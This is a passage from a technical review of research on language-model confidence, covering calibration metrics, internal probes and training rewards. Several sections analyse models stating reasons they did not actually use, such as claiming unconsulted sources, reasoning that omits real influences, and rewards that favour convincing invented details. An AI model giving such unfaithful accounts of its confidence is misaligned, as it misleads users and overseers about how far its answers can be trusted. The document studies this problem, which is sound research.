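Which model is more faithful depends on the estimate of confidence used. QwQ-32B is slightly more faithful by repeated samples, and DeepSeek-R1-8B is more faithful by the other two estimates. The estimates also differ on which questions a model is more confident about. By the hidden-state estimate, QwQ-32B was more confident on *Humanity's Last Exam* than on a set of legal questions (0.820 against 0.766), but by the token-probability estimate it was less confident (0.607 against 0.737). Scale is part of the problem. The token-probability measure has no natural upper limit,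 so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap it at 1, and a different divisor would change the gap between confidence and wording.

Gani and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason does not by itself make its wording more faithful, and that prompts that help ordinary models mostly don't help reasoning models. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were usually better calibrated. The two findings are compatible because Yoon and colleagues compared a stated number with the correctness of the final answer, while Gani and colleagues compared the wording of the model's reasoning steps with estimates of its internal confidence.

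Any measure based on repeated samples will give a high score to a model that makes the same mistake every time with near-certain stated confidence. In Ding's tests, GPT-4.1's samples often contained the same wrong answer, so a high cMFG score is not evidence that the answers are correct.

Agreement among samples is also an imperfect measure of the model's own uncertainty, because it depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the samples are normally identical, however uncertain the model is. Yona and colleagues point out that post-training tends to concentrate a model's outputs on a few likely responses, which also increases agreement. Researchers therefore have reason to look inside the network to find out what the stated number reflects.

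### Components that raise the stated number

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at the current token. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the attention heads and MLP blocks that make a model state high confidence in wrong answers. They tested two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate reply, stated its confidence from 0 to 99.

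To find the relevant components, Zhao and colleagues replaced wrong answers with the right ones in the text that the model read before stating its confidence. They kept the cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers, then traced which components accounted for the drop. In both models, the effect came mainly from a small set of components in the middle and late layers, and the set was much the same across datasets. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

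Adjusting ten of these components also improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. For Llama, going from a moderate adjustment to a slightly stronger one lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger adjustment must have made the stated confidence worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A curve fitted to labelled answers gave a lower ECE, 0.008, without changing the network, so the experiment's value is in identifying where the high stated confidence comes from.

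Zhao and colleagues tested whether these components respond to correctness. With Qwen on PopQA, replacing the model's wrong answer with the right one lowered its preference for high numbers by 8.50 on their scale. A different plausible but wrong answer lowered it by 7.71, and an unrelated answer of similar length by 8.68. In each case the search found at least seven of the same ten components. They conclude that the model's confidence reflects what it said rather than what is true.

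This doesn't show that the stated confidence is unfaithful. A model that would have answered "architect" should, if it reports faithfully, state less confidence in "politician", even if "politician" is right. The high starting level is better evidence of a problem, because the models stated high confidence in a great many wrong answers, and the same few components raised the number on every dataset. Zhao and colleagues also selected cases in which the right answer lowered the model's confidence. When they studied cases in which it raised confidence, the top ten components were completely different, so the components that inflate confidence aren't the whole mechanism.

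### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence might depend more on whether the model is prepared to stand by its answer than on whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this with a procedure adapted from animal experiments, in which a rat makes a choice and then decides whether to wait for a reward. In the model version, a model answers a question and rates its confidence without knowing what comes next. Later it sees its answer again and decides whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

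Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well each confidence signal predicted the later decision and how well it predicted correctness. The signals were a rating in words, a number from 0 to 100, and the probability the model had assigned to its chosen option. The main tests ran four non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on each of two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the decision minus AUROC for correctness |
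|---|---|---|
| Confidence rating in words | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated number | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

Both kinds of stated confidence usually predicted the decision much better than they predicted correctness. The option's probability predicted the decision and correctness about equally well. When Kumaran used all three signals together to predict correctness, the two kinds of stated confidence added almost nothing beyond the option's probability.

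Stated confidence could predict whether the model withholds an answer better than it predicts correctness simply because it is a rough estimate of correctness and the model withholds any answer whose confidence falls below some threshold. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option's probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the later decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. This suggests that stated confidence includes something about commitment that isn't evidence for the answer, though the conclusion depends on how well the option's probability measures that evidence.

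The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. In two Gemma models, the hidden state just after the answer contained information about the later decision before the model had seen the instruction to make one. That state reflected the decision more than the answer's correctness. In Gemma 4, Kumaran changed how often the model withheld its answer by pushing the hidden state along a direction associated with stated confidence.

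*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports part of this account. Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after controlling for token probabilities. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.16–0.27, and fitting a curve lowered this to 0.005–0.032. The researchers take the low ECE as a sign that stated confidence was sound apart from its scale. The abstention result is better evidence, since a fitted curve can produce a low ECE even from uninformative numbers.

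Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect the model's tendency to stand by an answer. This is close to what Yona and colleagues mean by confidence, which is that the model would give the same answer again. The option's probability is usually a better guide to whether the answer is right.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) claim that models represent their accuracy internally but do not use this information when they state confidence. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four datasets. For each model, they fitted one linear probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. A linear probe assigns a weight to every entry of the hidden state, so its weights define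 a direction in the space of possible hidden states.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions, and the stated-confidence probe up to 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. Miao and Ungar infer that the model has an internal signal of when it is likely to be wrong but bases its stated confidence on a separate signal.

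The near-zero similarity is weaker evidence than it appears. The hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Perpendicular directions can also carry related information, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes. The two probes came from different prompts as well, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence.

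Miao and Ungar used a different method and got a different result. They subtracted the model's average hidden state at low stated confidence from its average at high stated confidence, and did the same for low and high accuracy. When the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, the similarity between the two resulting directions reached +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, an effect they call "reasoning contamination". These extremes come from different layers (21 and 15), so the drop within any one layer may be smaller, but the similarity was negative in every layer when the model did both tasks together.

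Miao and Ungar have stronger evidence that the confidence direction affects the stated number, because they changed the hidden state and observed the result. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state one way along this direction lowered average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 18%, and pushing it the other way raised it to 86%. They then built a system that reads the accuracy probe and pushes the stated number towards the probe's estimate, and they report that this made calibration four to seven times better. That is useful, but the outside system connects the internal signal to the number, so the result doesn't show that the model can report the signal unaided.

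The main disagreement with Yona and colleagues is over whether such a signal exists for most questions. They doubt that models have a general internal marker of truth, because probes often fail on new kinds of questions. The probe that Damani and colleagues fitted to their correctness-only model barely separated right answers from wrong ones, which supports this doubt. Training could make stated confidence both more faithful and more accurate if the signal is present and the model doesn't use it. Without the signal, even a perfectly faithful model would be certain of some wrong answers.

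### What calibration training changes inside a model

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with the same reward as RLCR. Accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model's confidence helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

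The reported starting ECE is probably too low. Before training, stated confidence averaged 0.869 and accuracy was 0.345, and ECE can't be smaller than the difference, 0.524. Other tables in the paper give ECEs between 0.036 and 0.133 after training, and all of them show a large improvement. The improvement was smaller on TriviaQA, where ECE fell only from 0.242 to 0.211 because the model went from overconfident to underconfident. After training, it was right 68% of the time but its stated confidence averaged about 48%.

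Guo and colleagues compared the probabilities that the original and trained models gave to each token. Training changed the probabilities of the confidence digits most and hardly changed those of the reasoning before them. They also decoded the hidden state at each layer as if it came from the last layer, to see which confidence number the model favoured at that point. The original model ended with most of the probability on high numbers for both right and wrong answers, whereas the trained model's late layers favoured low numbers for many of the wrong ones.

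Training barely changed the overall geometry of the hidden states at the point where the model writes its confidence, in any layer. Guo and colleagues conclude that the original model already had a weak confidence signal, and that training mainly improved how the late layers turn it into a number. Their conclusion fits the results well, but a measure of overall geometry can miss a small change in one direction, and stated confidence may depend on only one direction.

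The late layers also don't seem to produce the uncertainty by themselves. When Guo and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the confidence digits, the output barely changed, while replacing it at random points in the reasoning had a larger effect on average. So the model probably builds up information about its uncertainty as it reasons and converts it into a number near the end. They treat this test as suggestive because each replacement altered the state of only one token.

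For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning. An answer earned 5 points if it was right and unmarked, 3.5 if right and marked, 0 if wrong and marked, and −2 if wrong and unmarked. If the model has probability p of being right, it earns 3.5p on average with the marker and 7p − 2 without it, so using the marker earns more when p is below about 57%. This training changed the hidden states in the late layers much more than the confidence training did, although the weights changed by similar amounts. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model had to develop a new internal state for the marker, but could use an existing one to give a final number.

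These results don't show that the trained model reports its own uncertainty. The correlation between its stated confidence and the share of its sampled answers that were correct rose from 0.180 to 0.524, but the model could have improved by learning which kinds of questions are hard for most models. Kadavath and colleagues' experiment with two models is a better test of self-knowledge. In that experiment, each model was only slightly more confident of success on questions that it alone answered correctly than on questions that only the other model answered correctly.

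### Training on faithfulness directly

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models mainly for faithfulness, meaning that the confidence a model states matches its own confidence. The models wrote a confidence score after every sentence of an answer. The researchers estimated the model's own confidence in each sentence by checking how consistent it was with repeated samples. Outputs received a higher reward when the stated scores were close to these estimates, with further rewards for correct answers, ordinary calibration and the right format.

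The new part of the method asks the model how faithful its confidences were. Let F be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close enough to the sampled estimate, and let F′ be the model's prediction of that share. The accuracy of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (F′ − F)².

If an output's faithfulness reward is above the average for its GRPO group, Liu and colleagues multiply the excess by 1 + Z. They leave below-average outputs and the other rewards unchanged. If 75% of an output's sentences are faithful, the multiplier is 2 when the model predicts 75% and 1.75 when it predicts 25%.

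Even a poor prediction therefore keeps most of the multiplier. Whatever the model predicts, the method gives faithful outputs considerably more weight than standard reinforcement learning does, and part of any gain could come from that extra weight. A comparison with a fixed multiplier of, say, 1.9 would separate the effect of the extra weight from that of the self-assessment.

They also use self-assessment to choose the training examples. The model first answers the questions in ordinary words and scores how well its wording matched its confidence. They then rank the examples by this score and select half from the top and half from the bottom. After training, another language model can turn the numbers into phrases such as "probably", so a developer can change the style without repeating the reinforcement learning.

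Liu and colleagues report that metacognitive feedback improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, and that the models became better at judging their own performance and kept their accuracy. They trained the models on one dataset and tested them on ten tasks. The 63% is the largest gain, not a typical one. They measured success by agreement with repeated samples, but a model can repeat the same mistake across samples.

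The rewards for faithfulness and for calibration also conflict on such questions. Suppose a model gives the same answer each time it is asked a given question of a certain kind, but is right on only half of these questions. Its faithful confidence is 100%, and its calibrated confidence is 50%. If the reward penalized the squared distance from each target equally, the model would do best by stating 75%, which is neither faithful nor calibrated.

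## Whether the rationale gives the real grounds for the number

A model can state a sensible confidence and give a false reason for it. In the Jerlov Award example, the model wrote that reliable sources had no information on the 2018 winner, although it had apparently consulted no sources. Its answer was wrong and its stated confidence was 0.25, so RLCR's reward is −0.25² = −0.0625. The reward would have been the same if the model had written that it knew little about oceanographers, which is more likely the real reason.

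SaySelf's and RL-ARC's rewards also have no term for what the rationale contains. Two outputs with the same answer and numbers therefore get the same reward even if only one gives the true rationale, and GRPO treats them as equally good. Similarly, a correctness-only reward gives no extra credit for a truthful number.

This argument doesn't show that rationales are false, since the reward doesn't favor false ones either. Their content comes from pretraining, the prompt and, in SaySelf, the rationales that the model imitates, and any of these may make it accurate. But if the content becomes less accurate during training, the reward won't correct it.

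### Why a useful rationale need not be true

The main reply to this argument is that the model writes the rationale before the number, so the rationale can affect which number it states. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for writing a particular rationale is the average of p² − (c − p)² over the numbers c that the model might then state. Training therefore favours rationales that lead to numbers close to p.

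A rationale can help a model state a calibrated number without being true. Suppose a model is right on 80% of one kind of question and 20% of another. It writes "the sources agree" before stating 80% and "the sources conflict" before stating 20%, though it has consulted no sources. The phrases record the model's estimate, which it then states as a number, and the numbers are perfectly calibrated. If the model swapped the two phrases but kept the same number for each question, it would earn the same reward.

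A useful rationale can also be incomplete. The number depends on the question, the reasoning and the answer as well as on the rationale, so the model can mention a minor doubt and leave out the main one. If the model states 0.25 with a rationale and would have stated 0.30 without one, the rationale explains little of its low confidence.

Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence is largely settled before it writes a rationale. Cacioli describes a 2026 study in which models computed their confidence while generating the answer, stored it near the answer and retrieved it when they had to state it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer without reasoning first. It stated nearly the same confidence as it did after reasoning, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.90 on three sets of questions.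 On the main test set, 67% of its immediate answers matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning.

Those models had not learned to write a rationale about their confidence first, and a model trained to do so may depend on it more. The RLCR model was somewhat less well calibrated when it skipped the rationale. Guo and colleagues also argue that their trained model's confidence comes from information built up during the reasoning. They compared outputs by how strongly the effects of training were concentrated on the confidence digits, and found that confidence had shifted 86% more in the top quarter than in the bottom quarter. This only weakly supports their view, because a large change in the digits' probabilities will usually change the number a lot, wherever the information came from.

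### What SaySelf's ratings measure

Xu and colleagues tried to measure whether SaySelf's rationales were faithful. For 100 questions from each dataset, they sampled several responses, gave them to GPT-4 with the rationale, and asked it to score from 1 to 10 how faithfully the rationale expressed the uncertainty in the responses. They prioritized questions with several distinct responses. The table compares SaySelf with the original model, prompted to explain its confidence, and with a model trained to state its self-consistency.

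| Dataset | Original model, prompted | Trained on self-consistency | SaySelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6.5 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 7.8 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| StrategyQA | 5.9 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| FEVER | 6.2 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| HaluEval | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| ParaRel | 7.0 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

SaySelf scored highest of all the methods tested on every dataset except StrategyQA. Xu and colleagues attribute the exception to StrategyQA's yes-or-no format, which usually leaves only one or two distinct responses to compare and makes the scores noisy.

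A high score means the rationale mentions the points on which the model's samples disagree. In one example, the samples placed the Howard Centre in Letchworth, Welwyn Garden City or Cambridge, and the rationale described the location as uncertain. This helps a reader decide what to check. But the model might have stated low confidence only because it is often wrong about founding dates, and GPT-4 would have given the rationale the same score.

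GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with human ratings. This shows that people judge the match between rationale and samples much as GPT-4 does, but not that the rationale gives the cause of the number, because neither the people nor GPT-4 could see that cause. The comparison also favours SaySelf, since GPT-4 wrote its training rationales and then graded the results by nearly the same standard. Xu and colleagues warn that if the sampled reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answers, the rationales may too.

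### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Sarfati and colleagues ran a more direct test on a smaller forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. Its prompts contained news articles, and it reasoned about them before stating a probability. For 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time, drew three forecasts from each prompt and compared their average with that for the full prompt. The average forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of these (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt.

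The 23% is a rough estimate. With only three forecasts per prompt, some of the five-point shifts are probably due to chance, and in those cases the missing article had no influence that the reasoning could have included. The measure of wording counts shared words and character sequences, so it can miss a change in one decisive sentence or pick up changes unrelated to the missing article.

Sarfati and colleagues then added a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, to the prompts for 489 questions. The model followed the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. This is reassuring about large, recent pieces of evidence, but a model that mentions every article in its prompt would pass this test without revealing which ones it relied on.

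Sarfati and colleagues also fitted a probe to the model's hidden states to estimate whether its answer was correct. In the 107 cases where the forecast changed but the reasoning didn't, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. This shows only that the hidden states contain information that the text omits, since they must differ somewhere if the model goes on to state a different number. It doesn't show that the model is concealing that information, although their term for the probe, "lie detector", suggests it is.

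The reasoning can also favour a conclusion the model already leans towards. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured a model's initial belief by its answer probabilities before any reasoning. When Mistral 7B had a strong initial belief about a common-sense question, it wrote shorter reasoning, spent less of it rejecting the alternatives and was more likely to end with its initial answer. Easy questions need less discussion, which may explain part of this pattern, but not why the model also tended to keep wrong answers in which it had a strong initial belief. A model already set to state 95% might likewise write a rationale that raises few doubts.

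These experiments examined the reasoning before an answer or forecast, and none tested a rationale written to explain a confidence number. Gani and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, describe such reasoning as often only weakly connected to the process that produces the answer. There is no obvious reason to expect a rationale to be more closely connected to the process that produces the number when the reward also ignores the rationale's content.

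### A forecasting model with a gradient mask

Training can damage the link between the reasoning and the number. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning an American football game from a given point in play, so the probability is itself the answer. When they rewarded the model with the Brier score of its estimate against the result of that one game, its calibration got worse and its reasoning became incoherent.

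A likely reason is that reinforcement learning gives the reasoning and the number the same score. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning but loses. A sound argument that ends in 70% scores −0.49, and a muddled one that ends in 50% scores −0.25, so training favours the muddled one. This kind of luck averages out over enough games, but the score still depends only on the number and the outcome.

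To reduce the luck, Singh and colleagues replaced the result of the game with the share of past games that teams won from a similar position. If that share is 70%, a forecast of 70% now gets the best possible score every time. They also kept the training signal away from the reasoning, either by having the model state the probability directly or by applying a gradient mask. For a single output, a masked update has the form

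update = A × Σ mₜ ∇ log P(tokenₜ, given the earlier tokens).

Here A is how much better the output scored than expected, and ∇ log P is the change in the weights that would make a token more likely. The mask mₜ is 1 for the tokens of the forecast and 0 for the tokens of the reasoning, so the reward adjusts only how the model gets from the reasoning to the number.

With the mask, the model's forecast still followed from the reasoning it wrote, whereas ordinary training corrupted that reasoning. This supports the claim that rewarding the number doesn't protect the reasons. The mask doesn't reward good reasons either. It mostly preserves the model's earlier way of reasoning, but not entirely, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the forecast. A forecast can also follow from an argument that played no part in producing it. The version that matched the betting market's calibration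 gave its forecast without any reasoning.

Ordinary training on outcomes can still produce good forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained reasoning models on about 100,000 true-or-false forecasting questions, 10,000 of them real and the rest synthetic, with safeguards to keep training stable. An ensemble of seven runs had a Brier score of 0.190, better than the scores of much larger frontier models. That score measures only the forecasts, so it would be the same even if the reasoning before them made no sense.

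### Testing a reason by changing it

One way to test a rationale is to edit it. The tester keeps the question, the reasoning and the answer fixed, deletes or reverses the stated doubt, and lets the model write the number again. Any edit might change the number a little, so the tester also needs a version that rewords the doubt without changing its meaning. If deleting the doubt raises the stated confidence from 0.3 to 0.7 but rewording it leaves the number near 0.3, the number depends on the doubt.

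The model that writes "the sources conflict" would pass this test, because its number depends on that phrase. To find out whether a rationale is true, the tester has to change the circumstance it describes. HotpotQA suits this because the tester controls which paragraphs the model receives. Suppose the model outputs a confidence of 0.3, with the rationale that no paragraph gives the director's birthplace. The tester adds a paragraph with the birthplace and, in a separate run, an irrelevant paragraph of the same length. If only the birthplace paragraph raises the confidence, the stated reason was probably real. If both raise it equally, the model was responding to the amount of text. If neither does, the reason was false or too minor to matter. The tester has to hold the answer fixed, since a new paragraph may lead the model to a different answer with a different chance of being right.

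When the stated reason is a lack of knowledge, the tester can supply that knowledge, much as Kadavath and colleagues did with the Wikipedia article for the rodeo question. Testing whether a rationale is complete is harder, because the tester has to change things the rationale doesn't mention, as Sarfati and colleagues did with the news articles, and can never try every influence.

Another test is to hide the number and ask readers to guess it from the rationale. If they guess better with the rationale than from the question and answer alone, the rationale contains information about the number. Phrases such as "I'm very unsure" would reveal the number without explaining it, so the tester should remove them first. A rationale that explains nothing is less likely to pass if readers have to predict how the model will respond when the question changes.

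Explanations can make people more confident that they understand a model without clearly helping them predict what it will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy over 700 questions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain small enough to be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

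### What longer explanations do to readers

The same thing happens when people judge whether an answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) showed people answers from language models with explanations that varied in length and in how uncertain they sounded. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the answer, as they should. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

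This is a reason for caution about rationales, because they make the output much longer, and the extra text might lead readers to trust the answer more even though it lists reasons for doubt. Rationales might instead make readers trust the answer less, since the explanations in the study were about the answer and not the model's uncertainty. A fair test would show readers the same answers and confidence numbers with and without rationales, and measure which version helps them decide better which answers to rely on.

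Retrieved evidence doesn't prevent overconfidence either. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested people who had retrieved passages, model explanations or both to help them judge claims. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgments were wrong. People who had only explanations were less confident than people who had retrieved passages, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

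### LACIE: training on a listener's decision

If the effect on readers is what matters, a developer can train on it. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a model to write answers that a listener accepts when they are right and rejects when they are wrong. A second language model played the listener. The method has four steps:

1. Mistral 7B writes ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, with a prompt to express its confidence.
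2. A program removes the answer itself from each response, so that the listener has to judge by the wording.
3. The listener, also Mistral 7B, gives a probability of accepting the answer. A probability above 0.66, the median in the training data, counts as acceptance.
4. The researchers pair responses to the same question and train the model to prefer the better one, using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred output more likely relative to the other.

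The two best outcomes, ranked equally, are that the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Rejecting a right answer is next, and accepting a wrong answer is worst.

Training raised the AUROC of the listener's acceptance probabilities from 0.54 to 0.74 on new trivia questions, while training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.58. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then showed responses to five people, leaving out questions whose answers the participants already knew. The participants accepted 32 of the original model's 42 wrong answers, but only 17 of the trained model's 41. They accepted 31 right answers from the original model and 30 from the trained one.

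This is direct evidence that training can help readers, though the study was small. Part of the improvement may come from refusals, because readers can reject "I don't know" without relying on the model's tone. In the automatic test, the trained model gave no answer to 25% of questions, compared with 0.8% for the original. The training also carried over to TruthfulQA, where the share of truthful responses rose from 27% to 55% while the share of informative ones fell from 99% to 90%.

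Unlike RLCR's reward, LACIE's depends on the whole response, including the rationale. Two responses with the same answer and stated number can therefore earn different rewards if one is more convincing. But when the answer is right, the reward favours whatever convinces the listener, and invented details can do that as well as real ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the trained model added more details and sometimes took a more authoritative tone when it was right. When asked which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." A listener would probably accept the correct answer, but the rationale contains no reason.

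A yes-or-no decision also gives the model an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted right answer or a rejected wrong one, 0.5 for a rejected right answer, and 0 for an accepted wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p if the listener accepts it and (1 − p) + 0.5p if the listener rejects it. Acceptance has the higher expected reward when p is above two-thirds, so a model that maximized this reward would sound as convincing as it could whether p was 70% or 99%.

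Scoring the listener's probability would remove that incentive. If q is the probability that the listener assigns to the answer after reading the response, a reward of −(q − y)² is highest on average when q = p, by the same algebra as for a stated number. The model would do best to leave the listener 70% sure of an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. But a true rationale and a false one that left the listener equally sure would still get the same reward. A listener that could look up the stated facts would catch some false rationales, but not those that cite true facts that didn't influence the model's confidence.

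## When the reward's guarantee holds for a trained model

RLCR's theorem shows that a model earns the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being right. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce a model that does this. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward to train three other models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, and their ECE on new HotpotQA questions was between 0.18 and 0.24. These models had to answer from memory, without paragraphs to read, and they saw half as many training questions. Stating the true probability earns the highest expected reward in both experiments, so the reward alone can't explain the difference.

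### How GRPO can undo a truthful reward

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward. Its original form then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps the updates about the same size whatever the scale of the reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division can make a model extremely overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

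One study trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event, with the logarithmic rule as the reward. The first model was a table of adjustable probabilities that stood in for a language model. It was trained on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes", and chose a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. The expected reward is highest when that number equals the category's true rate. With standard GRPO, the model learned to state 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category with a rate below it.

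They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real laboratory experiments. The model had to predict whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The table compares standard GRPO, GRPO without the division, PPO, and RLOO, which measures each output's reward against the average of the others in its group.

| Algorithm | ECE, simulated | AUROC, simulated | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
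|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

If the probabilities are rounded to a yes or a no, all four algorithms are about equally accurate, so a developer who measured only accuracy would miss the problem. Bereket and Leskovec took the GRPO model for the gene result from late in the run, when its reward on held-out data had been falling for some time, so the result reflects the end of training rather than the best GRPO achieved.

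For example, suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the two outputs in a group state 0.68 and 0.72. Under the Brier score, the higher number earns 0.024 more if the event happens and 0.056 less if it doesn't. These differences cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.024 = 0.3 × 0.056, so training doesn't push the stated probability away from 0.7. After the division, the output with the better Brier score gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether or not the event happens. The higher number then averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training pushes the stated probability up.

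The same thing happens with any smooth proper rule when the numbers in a group are close together. For a small increase in c, such a rule makes the loss on a wrong outcome c/(1 − c) times the gain on a right one, and this ratio is what makes the truthful number the best report. Dividing by the spread makes the loss and the gain equal. The average push is then proportional to

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

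which is the slope of the linear reward that rounds every probability to 0 or 1. Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the logarithmic rule, but they calculated the bias for the Brier score as well and found a similar pattern.

In their experiments, every output in a group faced the same outcome. In question answering, one group can contain both right and wrong answers. When it does, the division uses the same spread for all of them, so the ratio of loss to gain within the group doesn't change. The bias should therefore be strongest on questions where the model's answers are all right or all wrong. Removing the division adds no work, and both Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues trained without it, so this bias doesn't affect their results.

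### Whether accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that a reward like RLCR's faces a more basic obstacle, because in an overconfident model the change in the weights that raises accuracy conflicts with the change that improves calibration.

Their proof treats the model's confidence on a question as an average over all the outputs it might write. If right outputs tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones, then making right outputs more likely also raises the average confidence. For a model that is already overconfident, this is the wrong direction. In symbols, the alignment between the two changes is

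−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(correctness, confidence),

where ℓ is the calibration loss. This is negative whenever the model is overconfident and its confidence correlates with correctness.

The proof is incomplete because it holds accuracy fixed when deriving how calibration changes. Suppose half of a model's outputs are right, and it states a confidence of 0.9 on the right ones and 0.8 on the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 above its accuracy. If training raises the share of right outputs to 60% without changing these confidences, average confidence rises to 0.86 but is only 0.26 above accuracy. This kind of change can never raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy, because the confidences on right and wrong outputs can differ by at most 1.

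RLCR also compares each confidence with whether that particular answer is correct, not with an average. The Brier term subtracts 0.01 from the reward for a right answer given at 0.9 confidence, and 0.64 for a wrong answer given at 0.8. So while a model is overconfident, the Brier term itself penalises right answers less than wrong ones, and the conflict in the proof doesn't arise.

Ma and colleagues, however, report a real loss of accuracy. Their remedy, DCPO, applies the reward for correctness only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the reward for confidence only to the tokens of the confidence number. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and evaluated it on five test sets.

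| Method | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | Accuracy, five sets | ECE, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, no number requested | 90.4% | 42.5% | 29.2% | 60.4% | n/a |
| Correctness only, number requested | 88.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 90.2% | 32.8% | 24.1% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 90.2% | 41.6% | 28.3% | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR's average accuracy is 4.3 points below DCPO's, and the gap is mostly on the harder sets. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a nine-point gap is fewer than three problems per run, averaged over four runs. But the gap also appears on larger sets. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on MATH was 36.3% with correctness-only training, 28.8% with RLCR and 36.5% with DCPO.

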